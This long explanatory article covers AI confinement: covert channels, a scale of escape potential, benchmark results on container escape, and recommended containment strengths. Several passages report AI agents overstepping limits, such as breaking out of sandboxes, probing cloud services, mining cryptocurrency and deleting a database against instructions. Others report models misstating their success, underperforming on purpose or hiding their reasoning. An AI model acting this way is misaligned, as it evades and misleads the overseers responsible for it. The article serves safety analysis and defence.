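# How likely an AI system is to escape confinement, and what it takes to hold it

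## What confinement means and the four levels of escape potential

AI confinement, also called AI containment or AI boxing, is the practice of keeping an AI system from affecting or reaching anything outside a set boundary, except through channels that its operators permit. An escape is any unpermitted effect or access beyond that boundary. A system that sends one forbidden message has escaped, even if it never copies itself. The boundary consists of the software and hardware between the system and the outside, and the people who can open it.

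Computer security researchers have studied how to run untrusted programs since the early 1970s. AI safety researchers took up the problem about forty years later because they worried about machines more intelligent than the people guarding them. Ordinary software needs little confinement, while a general intelligence may be impossible to hold forever, so anyone confining a system must first judge what sort of system it is. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a scale for this that grades a system's escape potential from 0 to 3.

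### A program that must keep a secret

A program that calculates people's taxes has to read the customer's income, return a completed tax return, and give its maker enough information to send a bill. It should release nothing else. The customer can deny the program access to her other files, and operating systems have long been able to enforce that. It is much harder to stop the program from passing her income, which it is allowed to read, to its maker.

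*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave this difficulty its name. Lampson called the user's side the customer and the hired program the service. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot transmit the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson contrasted leaks, which generally leave no sign, with miscalculations, which leave wrong answers that the customer can use as evidence when she asks for compensation.

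He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either immediately or later. Examples include a file in the owner's directory and a temporary file that the owner checks before the service deletes it. A file lock can also be a storage channel. If the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another reads it, one program can set the lock and another can test for it, which transmits one bit.

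Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce, in this case the bill. If the maker can charge any whole number of dollars from 100 to 1,123, there are 1,024 possible bills. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, one bill can carry ten bits, enough to tell the maker which of 1,024 income bands the customer falls into. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills could cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

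Covert channels, in his sense, are things nobody intended for communication at all, such as the load on the machine. The service varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, and another program running at the same time detects the changes in the machine's performance. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect is not exactly zero. Even a slow channel can do harm. At a hypothetical one bit per second, it would carry 86,400 bits a day, or nearly 11,000 characters of plain text. Security engineers have since widened the term to include storage channels. For AI, the wider sense is more useful because it covers any path that carries information without having been built to do so.

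Lampson thought the obvious remedy, total isolation, was quite impractical. It would forbid the confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system, because even innocuous-looking requests can leak information. He instead proposed confining every program the service calls, unless the customer trusts it, and letting the customer decide what goes into each remaining channel. She would calculate the bill herself from published prices, and the vendor could only accept or refuse it. The operating system would make the machine's load follow a pattern she specified, slowing the program down or adding spurious disk traffic if necessary. If this used too much of the machine's capacity, she could settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

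Lampson thought that the number of channels in an operating system is surprisingly large but finite, and that blocking them is feasible. But he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a boundary built his way blocks only the leaks someone has listed. He also pointed out that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. The strength of a boundary is therefore separate from the escape potential of the system inside it, and knowing only one of them is not enough to tell whether the system will stay confined.

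### From leaky programs to AI systems

Lampson's service has no plans of its own. It leaks only if its owner wrote the leak into it, and the worst it can do is give information away. An AI system may have neither limit. It may find a channel that no human designed or knew about, and it may use that channel to act on the outside world as well as to send information to someone there.

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) defined the AI confinement problem in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to "leakproof" a technological singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. Yampolskiy had the modest aim of proposing a protocol for a more secure environment, which might delay harm from the singularity while people benefited from it. He ranked kinds of communication with a confined system by how much information they let through, worked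 out which questions would be safe to ask it, and examined social engineering attacks, in which the system talks a person into doing something dangerous. Lampson's covert channels also apply to AI systems. In *The AI containment problem*, a short essay for general readers, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends signals in Morse code by controlling the fan that cools its processor.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, came at the matter from the laboratory. Their subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Nobody knows what capabilities or motivations such a system would have, so a prudent team would test it thoroughly before using it, and the tests have to happen somewhere. The definition of containment follows from that need, and Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017),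 in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, spell it out. Containment is the set of barriers that stop an AGI from doing certain things while people test it and work with it:

- falsifying tests or monitoring so as to look safe;
- gaining access to more resources;
- planting dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software built into devices;
- hacking computers on the internet.

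Only the last of these requires an internet connection. The monitoring equipment in the same room is also outside the boundary, so a system that tampers with it has escaped. Such tampering corrupts the evidence its operators would use to judge whether the system was safe.

Babcock and colleagues argue that an AI might try to escape because of "basic AI drives". According to this thesis, an advanced AI with almost any goal will develop subgoals such as self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. They allow that the thesis may be false, but suggest that it would still give an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. That makes it a sensible assumption for designing a barrier, but a poor basis for estimating how often an AI will try to escape. They see containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with sturdier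 safety properties, such as a disposition to let humans find and fix the system's faults, rather than as a permanent solution.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates Lampson's problem of the customer, the service and the bill for present-day AI agents. These agents act in repeated steps through tools such as a command line or a browser.

Anyone building a boundary for such a system works with a small stock of parts, most of them older than the AI systems they now hold. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which a program runs apart from the host (the computer underneath) and the network. A container is a lightweight kind of sandbox that packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine is an entire computer imitated in software, with an operating system of its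 own, so that the program inside deals with simulated hardware. Egress is traffic leaving the boundary, and egress rules lay down what may leave. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. A zero-day is a vulnerability that is still unknown to those who could fix it when an attacker first exploits it. (Babcock and colleagues use "container" more loosely, for the whole containment system.)

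### The scale

Escape potential is one of four scales that Williams and Yampolskiy use to grade the AI itself. The others are autonomy, complexity of goals, and how readily people take it for human. The scales are part of a larger framework, which draws on theories of industrial accidents to help people find the risks of an AI application before it fails. A high grade on one scale does not imply a high grade on another. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it after users manipulated it into producing hate speech. Williams and Yampolskiy put Tay at level 2 for autonomy but at level 0 for escape potential, because it could only post text.

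The table gives their four levels of escape potential and their examples. The last column applies each level to the tax program and is not part of their scale.

| Escape level | What the system does | Example | The tax program at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no escape potential | Conventional software | Applies the tax tables and stops |
| 1 | May find unexpected behaviour that technically meets its goal but that nobody wanted | Genetic algorithms, which breed solutions by mutation and selection | Set to minimise the tax due, it enters an income of zero |
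| 2 | Intentionally tries to hack its environment | Advanced reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and reward | Looks for a flaw in the software that scores its tax returns and awards itself full marks |
| 3 | Has both the ability and the drive to get through most security and containment measures | AGI | Can defeat most of the defences around it, and sets out to do so |

The levels differ in kind as well as degree. A level 1 system stays inside its boundary but exploits a badly worded goal, and the remedy is to word the goal better. A level 2 system exploits the environment itself, meaning the simulator or the scoring program. A level 3 system must have both the ability and the drive to defeat defences that people built to confine it. A system with only one of these has no obvious place on the scale, although both cases are easy to imagine.

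The distinction between levels 1 and 2 depends on whether the system acts "intentionally", which its behaviour alone may not show. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an AI designed to maximise its score in a video game. In 2018 it found a series of seemingly random actions that exploited a bug and raised the score rapidly without making progress in the game. They count this as breaking a layer of confinement, because the system was supposed to move a character about and instead altered the score directly. The score would have looked the same whether the system was trying to hack the game or had stumbled on a high-scoring sequence of moves.

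### Four claims about what the levels mean

Williams and Yampolskiy attach four claims to the scale. Evidence could overturn any of them, but some are more secure than others.

The least contentious claim is that a level 0 system needs no confinement beyond the standard cybersecurity appropriate to where it runs. Yet Lampson's leaking service, which raised the whole confinement problem, was conventional software, level 0 on this scale. The claim still holds if "standard cybersecurity" includes precautions against programs whose makers are dishonest. The scale grades what a system may come to do on its own, not what somebody has built it to do.

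They also hold that confinement carries no guarantees, because researchers have proposed many measures that improve security but none that ensures safety. Lampson's doubt that the list of channels could ever be completed supports this, as does the software's record. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. This is good evidence that boundaries are not perfect, but it does not establish that a given system will find the flaw, and a boundary without a guarantee may still hold for as long as anyone needs it.

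A third claim concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited range of tasks. Williams and Yampolskiy regard distributional shift, a mismatch between the conditions of training and use, as a separate barrier to escape, since tricks that work in a simulator will tend to fail outside it. They add that the barrier weakens as simulators become more realistic, and that agents trained in realistic ones call for more caution. They see little risk of hostile escape at levels 1 and 2, but a level 2 system is by definition trying to hack its surroundings, so their view requires a barrier like this one to keep the attempt from doing harm. In 2021 they could assume that existing systems either didn't try to escape or couldn't get out of their simulations. The claim depends on that assumption, and is weakest where a system trains on the same kind of command line that it will later use at work.

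Their boldest claim is that confining a level 3 system indefinitely is impossible. They add that people can still benefit from a contained AGI "in a limited capacity" if security is robust in software, in hardware and against social engineering. The safeguards they prescribe get stricter with each level and include an air gap at the top. The impossibility does not follow from the definition of level 3, which describes a system able to get through most defences, not all of them. Yampolskiy is less categorical in his essay, which calls long-term secure confinement unlikely, a weaker claim that is easier to defend. There are theoretical arguments for the stronger claim, but they are not part of the scale. Limited use may be possible whether or not those arguments are right, since a boundary that will eventually fail may still hold for the length of a test.

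## Assigning an escape level to a system

Williams and Yampolskiy describe each level in a sentence but give no test for deciding which one a system belongs to. Their case studies assign the escape level by judgement, in a line or two. Anyone choosing a boundary needs a method that a colleague could repeat with the same result. A workable one is to list what the system can reach, measure whether it can break out, look for signs that it tries, and assign the highest level that the evidence supports. An average would obscure the runs in which the boundary matters, so a single documented escape attempt outweighs a long record of uneventful behaviour.

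### What hindsight does to a grade

Williams and Yampolskiy put the Roomba, a household robot vacuum cleaner, at level 0 on all four of their scales. They estimated that a malicious agent with full control of its movements could do a few hundred dollars' worth of damage. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. This was more harm than they had thought possible. The escape level rightly stayed at 0, because the robot was cleaning a floor its owner had told it to clean. A system can do harm without escaping, as the chatbot Tay also did when it put out hate speech through the channel Microsoft had given it.

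Williams and Yampolskiy give two escape levels to HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills members of the crew after discovering that they plan to disconnect it. Based on the whole story, they put HAL at level 2. It never broke out of containment, mostly because there was none, but it broke protocol to stop the crew from shutting it off. They say a fairer analysis would use what people knew before the accident, which gives level 0 because HAL's engineers had said it was "perfectly safe".

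This may be fair to the engineers, but it is a poor way to grade. The 0 was based on an assurance and a spotless record. Yet it was possible to know before anything went wrong that HAL controlled life support and navigation, that the crew had little insight into its workings, and that it was very difficult to deactivate. These facts don't establish level 2, but they make a confident 0 unreasonable. A low grade needs evidence as much as a high one does. For Tay, the evidence was how few things it could do, but for a system that can do many things, it has to come from tests that a more dangerous system would probably have failed.

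### Listing what the system can reach

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define three useful terms for the list. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. For an agent that writes software, the affordances might include a command line, a file system and a network connection. Its permissions might let it change one project's files and read another's. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that an affordance could enable, including unintended ones.

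A narrow output channel can let a system do more than it appears to allow. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a 2014 exploit in the video game *Super Mario World*, in which a human player with computer assistance altered the game's memory from inside the game and jumped to the end screen. They conclude that similar flaws may exist in any program meant to limit what an AI can output. The fact that a system can only press buttons is therefore a good reason to expect a low grade, but it does not guarantee one.

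The list also has to cover whatever acts on the system's output. Nobody ran Tay's posts as commands. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, also outputs only text, but when it serves as an agent, the surrounding software executes some of that text on a computer. The same model could deserve a 0 in a chat window and a 2 at a command line, so the grade applies to the model and its tools together.

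### Measuring whether it can break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, measures this ability directly with a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They published the benchmark in March 2026 and later updated the results.

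The design is a sandbox inside a sandbox. The model works in a container with a weakness the researchers planted, and the container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weakness. A file on the virtual machine, inaccessible from inside the container unless the model escapes, holds a line of text called the flag. A model that submits the exact flag has broken out of the container but is still confined by the virtual machine. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they planted. The model gets a command line, a network connection and, in most tasks, full administrator rights inside the container, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

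The 18 tasks fall into three layers:

- Four concern orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. A typical weakness is an account with more rights than it needs, which the operator can fix by removing them.
- Eight concern the runtime, which creates each container and keeps it apart from the host. Some of these containers have powers or host files they don't need, and others rely on outdated software.
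- Six concern the shared kernel. Most are published flaws that an update closes.

An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by estimating how long it would take a security professional, and two others checked the ratings. Every model had five attempts at each task. In the first round, each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table gives the results for two of the strongest models in that round, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

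| Difficulty | Tasks | What a task requires | Estimated time for a professional | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Spotting an obvious mistake or using a well-known technique | Up to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | Specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of attempts each |
| 4–5 | 5 | Research, or a deep understanding of the system | 30 minutes to 2 hours | None |

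Over all 18 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49%, or 44 of 90. Fourteen of Opus 4.5's successes came at difficulty 3 and none above it, so it must have escaped in all 30 attempts at the six easiest tasks. Smaller models did much worse, with 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released for anyone to run. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per attempt and falsely claimed success in 87% of its failures, so a grader who relied on its own account would have counted most of those failures as escapes.

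Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an uncontrolled agent or a human attacker could afford many of them. The success rate also rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. That trend is an average over many weaknesses, and a particular weakness may suddenly become exploitable at a budget no one has tried.

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues had newer models to test, including GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. This saturates the benchmark, meaning its tasks can no longer show whether a later model is better. In each of its 14 failed attempts, Mythos Preview had crashed the sandbox. The researchers count crashes as failures because in real use a crash attracts attention and ends the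 agent's access.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original budget. The update also gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 56%, not 49%. The 56% is most likely the share of tasks it solved at least once, since 10 out of 18 is 56%, and that would make it the right figure to compare with Mythos Preview's 100%. Either way, the earlier model solved none of the hardest tasks, and the later one, released less than five months afterward, solved all of them.

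### What a planted weakness can show

All 18 weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench belong to documented classes and have known solutions. The results therefore show that a model can find and exploit a familiar kind of weakness, but not that it could escape a container that has none. Careful configuration and timely updates would remove all 18, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended production system.

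How reassuring this is depends on how many sandboxes are well maintained, and the researchers' own experience is not encouraging. While they were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login credentials that were still active on the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the ones under test. The team disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed the features that the other routes depended on. Even specialists building a containment test left a way in by accident, and a planted weakness is a fair model of that kind of mistake.

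Judging whether a system could escape using zero-days requires other evidence, such as OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability. The top rating, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit zero-days in well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to exceed this threshold. The rating does not establish that Astra could escape from any particular sandbox, but an operator can no longer assume that such a model needs somebody else's mistake to escape.

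A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that recent training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they can't confirm this. Reluctance may be part of the reason. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response, and in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious worry. News Anyway reports that Astra's system card (the developer's published account of the model's tests and risks) states that Astra can underperform on purpose in adversarial settings without detection. A model may be able to do more than it showed in a test, so a low score supports a low grade only if there is good reason to think the model was trying.

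### Looking for signs that it tries

Tests of ability tell us little about what a system does when nobody has asked it to break out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, groups SandboxEscapeBench with other tests that measure different things. RedCode, which has more than 4,000 cases and covers 19 models, gives agents code already known to be risky and records whether they run it. SandboxEval checks the test environment itself for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. A good result on either test doesn't rule out an agent that looks for ways out on its own.

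Even a real escape may not show that a system has a drive to escape. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview* system card (2026) describes a test of an earlier internal version, in which a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The computer was supposed to reach only a few services. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message. This is strong evidence of ability but no evidence of a drive to escape, because the model was following instructions.

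The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the model then took extra steps to publicise the exploit on public websites. The instruction covered only getting out and contacting one person, so the publicity was an unpermitted effect beyond the boundary and an escape in its own right. The AI Incident Database also separates the requested escape from the posting in its record, *Incident 1613*.

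*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tests whether agents escape without being told to. The evaluation, which Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment, gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehaved far less often than earlier models had. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, so these rates are a poor guide to behavior in ordinary use, but they show that an agent may cross a boundary to complete a task that did not require it.

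Simple measures reduced how often the models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would at best turn one case in three into about one in 75. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report security weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran.

There are also signs outside purpose-built evaluations. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon's cloud services in an attempt to reach the internet after its proxy, the relay that handled its network traffic, had failed. An ordinary program would have returned an error. *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes how developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after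 it had connected to an outside server without authorisation.

Most of this behavior looks more like persistence at a task than a desire to escape. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz discusses another internal OpenAI model, which the company took offline until it had built new safeguards. He argues that such models will get around restrictions when they can to complete their assigned tasks, even when the user obviously would not want that. He considers this the most classic failure in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The Alibaba case fits this explanation less well, since the model reportedly tried to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative.

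The most useful sign for grading is a change of method after an obstacle, because a system that tries another route when the first one closes hasn't just stumbled on a gap. The model's written reasoning can also help if it mentions the restriction and then lays out a way around it. But this evidence has become less reliable. News Anyway reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it.

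### Three systems graded

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label. It can't take a second step in response to the first, and nothing executes its output. Williams and Yampolskiy do not grade one, but by the reasoning that gave Tay a 0, a finished classifier also gets a 0, because it can only produce a label. The grade would be the same if the label opened a security gate, even though a mistake there could be serious. Their wording leaves room to argue for level 1, unexpected behaviour that technically meets the goal, because classifiers often rely on pixel patterns that no human would notice, which makes them accurate in testing and easy to fool afterwards. But relying on those patterns doesn't let a classifier produce anything other than a label.

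Williams and Yampolskiy count the game-playing learner as having broken a layer of confinement. It comes from *Back to Basics*, in which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained programs to play Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. They started from one neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, made 798 randomly altered copies, and let each copy play the game. They then combined the 50 best into a new starting network, giving more weight to the higher scorers, and repeated the process. This procedure favours whatever raises the score and doesn't require a player to understand the game.

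In the game Qbert, one of three training runs produced a player that had discovered a bug. That player averaged 263,242 points over 30 evaluation games, while the players from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. It scored low in 22 of the 30 games, so it must have averaged close to a million points in the other eight.

Williams and Yampolskiy say the player altered its score directly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues claim only that it discovered an in-game bug, so the game may have awarded the points itself. The player's only outputs were joystick movements, its network did not change between evaluation games, and it usually failed to exploit the bug again. This is level 1 because selection found an undesirable way of meeting the stated goal, and there is no sign that the player was looking for a flaw. A learner that searched for bugs, and tried new ones after the programmers had fixed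 the old ones, would belong at level 2.

A 2026 coding agent with a command line is harder to grade. It can start almost any program the computer allows. Leading models can exploit known weaknesses in containers, and agents built on them sometimes bypass barriers without being asked to. Together, these facts justify level 2. An agent built on a weaker model may deserve a lower level, but only if someone has looked for attempts to bypass barriers and found none.

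Level 2 is the highest grade the evidence supports, with the strongest agents near the top of it. There is a serious case for putting those agents at level 3, because Mythos Preview solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench and OpenAI's description of a Critical model comes close to the ability that level 3 requires. But they lack the drive to escape that level 3 also requires. The documented attempts mostly served a task, occurred in a minority of cases even under temptation, and became much rarer with simple measures such as explaining the rules. A system determined to get through most of its defences would probably not stop because someone had explained the rules, although it might pretend to.

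The level 3 precautions can still apply. Williams and Yampolskiy extend the air gap and strict rules of interaction to any system that may reach level 3, and an agent built on a model rated Critical clearly may. Few companies would put an air gap around a coding assistant, which is a reason to give it fewer tools rather than to lower its grade.

These agents also overturn several things that Williams and Yampolskiy could reasonably say in 2021:

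- They wrote that current AI either made no attempt to escape or could not get out of its simulations. Both halves are now false for leading language models.
- They held that AI could do harm only through the power people had put directly in its control. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, as ChinaTechNews.com reports, and Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations during evaluations, according to News Anyway.
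- They observed that researchers did not commonly guard against escape, because nobody thought current systems capable of it. Developers now routinely run agents in sandboxes, and at least one tests for escape before release.

Their statement that no AI had shown it could establish a lasting presence on remote computers is harder to judge. Breaking into a computer and staying there undetected are different skills, and SandboxEscapeBench tests only for breaking out.

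### What one number leaves out

The coding agent was hard to grade because the scale combines a system's ability to escape with its inclination to try. A new model may be better at breaking out but less inclined to do it, so its level could stay the same even though both had changed. The two also need different remedies. Explaining the sandbox's rules to the model may reduce attempts, but it doesn't fix a flaw that the model could exploit if a malicious user told it to. It would be better to record ability and inclination separately and derive the level from both.

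The word "intentionally" in the definition of level 2 is another weak point. Williams and Yampolskiy give advanced reinforcement learners as their example of a system that hacks intentionally, but elsewhere in the paper they write that a reinforcement learner that hacks its environment doesn't "know" it is breaking the rules and simply does what its designers specified. Defining level 2 by whether the system keeps trying after it meets an obstacle would mostly resolve this, because an observer can test for that without settling what the system knows.

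Level 2 is also too broad. It covers systems that need very different boundaries, from a game-player that hunts for bugs in a simulator to an agent that can exploit zero-days in hardened systems but has no settled drive to escape. The existing tests suggest some intermediate steps in ability: exploiting an obvious configuration mistake, exploiting a published flaw that takes hours of expert work, and finding a zero-day. Opus 4.5 could exploit the obvious mistakes and some of the published flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit all the published flaws in the benchmark.

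A grade also goes out of date, and the scale doesn't record when a system was tested or in what configuration. Marchand and colleagues found that telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for roughly doubled its success on hard tasks. The same hints made little difference to GPT-5, except early in an attempt. The researchers also expect that better agent designs, with persistent memory or web search, could raise success rates. Further training can raise or lower the grade, as GPT-5.2's lower score suggests. A usable grade would therefore include the model version, its tools and permissions, its token budget and the date of the test. Changing any of these would be a reason to test again.

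### Grading by severity instead

Stix and colleagues instead grade what happens when control fails, using three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction.

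Stix and colleagues base the lower threshold on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold is about $1.4 billion. Anything below that is a deviation. The threshold for strict loss of control is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control over its future. Stix and colleagues say that none of these boundaries is exact.

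The taxonomy came from a review of 130 works that yielded 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were detailed enough for an estimate of economic damage, and four of those ended in extinction. Stix and colleagues plotted the 12 by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they used the same dollar figure to measure both, so their graph doesn't separate an expensive accident that ends quickly from a cheap one that nobody can stop. That distinction matters for confinement because a dormant copy of an AI system in a computer's firmware might cost nothing for years and still be very hard to remove.

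*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The internal OpenAI model that the company simply took offline would not qualify. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Accidental cases do not require an escape. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. If it already had access to the database, a stronger sandbox with the same permissions would not have helped.

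Severity and escape level are therefore different measures, and Williams and Yampolskiy's framework includes both. Besides the escape level, it records the maximum damage that a malicious agent could do through each thing the AI controls. The two entries are not independent, because a system that has escaped may control things that were never on the list.

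## Choosing a boundary strong enough for the level

The boundary needs a grade separate from the system's. The two grades are easy to confuse because AI safety researchers use the word "level" for both. Williams and Yampolskiy assign levels of escape potential to AI systems, but they also describe the *Super Mario World* exploit as "breaking a level of containment", where the level is part of the boundary. Babcock and colleagues use levels of containment to mean how strict the whole boundary is. Turchin (2021), who modelled AI confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, uses "levels" for successive lines of defence. "Level 3 containment" could therefore mean a box for a very dangerous system, a very strong box, or the third wall of a box. It is clearer to use "escape level" for the system and "containment strength" for the boundary.

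### What each escape level calls for

Williams and Yampolskiy recommend only standard cybersecurity at level 0. At levels 1 and 2, operators should also watch the system closely for undesirable behaviour and software exploits. From level 2 upwards, they should defend against the AI as if it were a "weak human adversary", teach their staff about the hazards of AI, and set up an ethics board. A system at level 3, or one that may reach it, needs an air gap, strict protocols for interacting with it, and advice from outside experts on AI safety.

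The rules for levels 2 and 3 depend on a system's highest grade on any of the four scales, not just its escape level, and this has odd results. Genetic algorithms are the standard example of escape level 1, but they are also an example of level 2 for complexity of goals, so a typical level 1 system already needs defences against a weak adversary. An AI that people can mistake for a human in unrestricted conversation gets a 3 for human likeness, so the rules, read literally, would require an air gap even for a chatbot that could not run commands. Because an air gap would not stop it from talking to people, the chatbot might still persuade someone to open the boundary.

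An operator cannot choose a boundary from the escape level alone, because the damage the AI could do also matters. If the AI controls something that could do great harm, that thing needs human oversight and conventional safeguards that do not rely on AI. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of robotic welding equipment, which has several layers of protection even though its control system is simple.

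### Agents that are no longer weak adversaries

A "weak human adversary" was a cautious assumption in 2021. To judge whether it still fits, it helps to have a ranking of human attackers, and RAND (2024), an American research organisation, provides one in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five groups by the skill and resources behind them:

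1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort;
3. cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees;
4. the world's leading state-backed groups on standard operations;
5. the same kind of institution on its top-priority operations.

A weak adversary belongs in the first group, or perhaps the second. RAND tells defenders facing the third group to assume that attackers have zero-days, are already inside, or have studied the system for longer than its developers. An agent that OpenAI would rate Critical can find zero-days and starts inside the boundary, so it belongs in at least the third group. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats misaligned models that may sabotage research or try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat.

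The comparison with people overstates some of an agent's abilities and understates others. RAND's list of 38 methods of attack includes armed break-ins, which no sandboxed agent could carry out, but an agent can try again for a dollar and a human insider cannot. "Weak human adversary" still suits an agent that can exploit only obvious configuration mistakes, but an agent that finds zero-days is closer to a skilled insider without physical access. A boundary for such an agent has to hold even when one of its parts has a flaw nobody knows about. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security from the third level up.

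### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues considered what developers would be willing to use. Earlier researchers had generally assumed a superintelligent system and therefore demanded a boundary that could not be circumvented. Developers in a competitive race would reject such a boundary because it would make them fall behind. The three grades of containment reflect what people in different situations would accept.

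| Containment | Examples | Cost | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | Low, because the tools must be simple and convenient | Teams that do not have an AGI yet and must keep one from escaping before they notice they have built it |
| Medium | Wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs; redundant live supervision, tested with drills; software emulation of each processor instruction; specialised hardware | Modest, with total costs staying in the same order of magnitude | Teams that know they may have a human-level AGI |
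| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; running the AI as an encrypted computation; a data centre in a very inaccessible place | Very high, in both speed and usefulness | Superintelligent systems |

A medium system uses some of the layers of a heavy one, and a light system uses some of the layers of a medium one. But a measure's grade depends largely on how much it burdens researchers. A reliable mechanism that causes no slowdown still counts as medium if it doesn't work with the programming tools researchers prefer. A team can therefore use the "medium" label to judge roughly how much of a burden a boundary will be, but not which attacks it will stop. Only the definition of heavy containment includes a security standard, which requires strong theoretical grounds for believing that nothing can get around it.

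Light containment makes practical sense when people would refuse to use a stronger boundary, but convenience can then end up determining its strength. The 2017 scheme would assign light containment to current coding agents because they fall short of AGI. But containers are a typical light measure, and Claude Mythos Preview broke out of them through every planted weakness in SandboxEscapeBench. Light tools may still be suitable for an agent of that ability, but they have to be configured much more carefully than is convenient.

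### Limits on what goes in and what comes out

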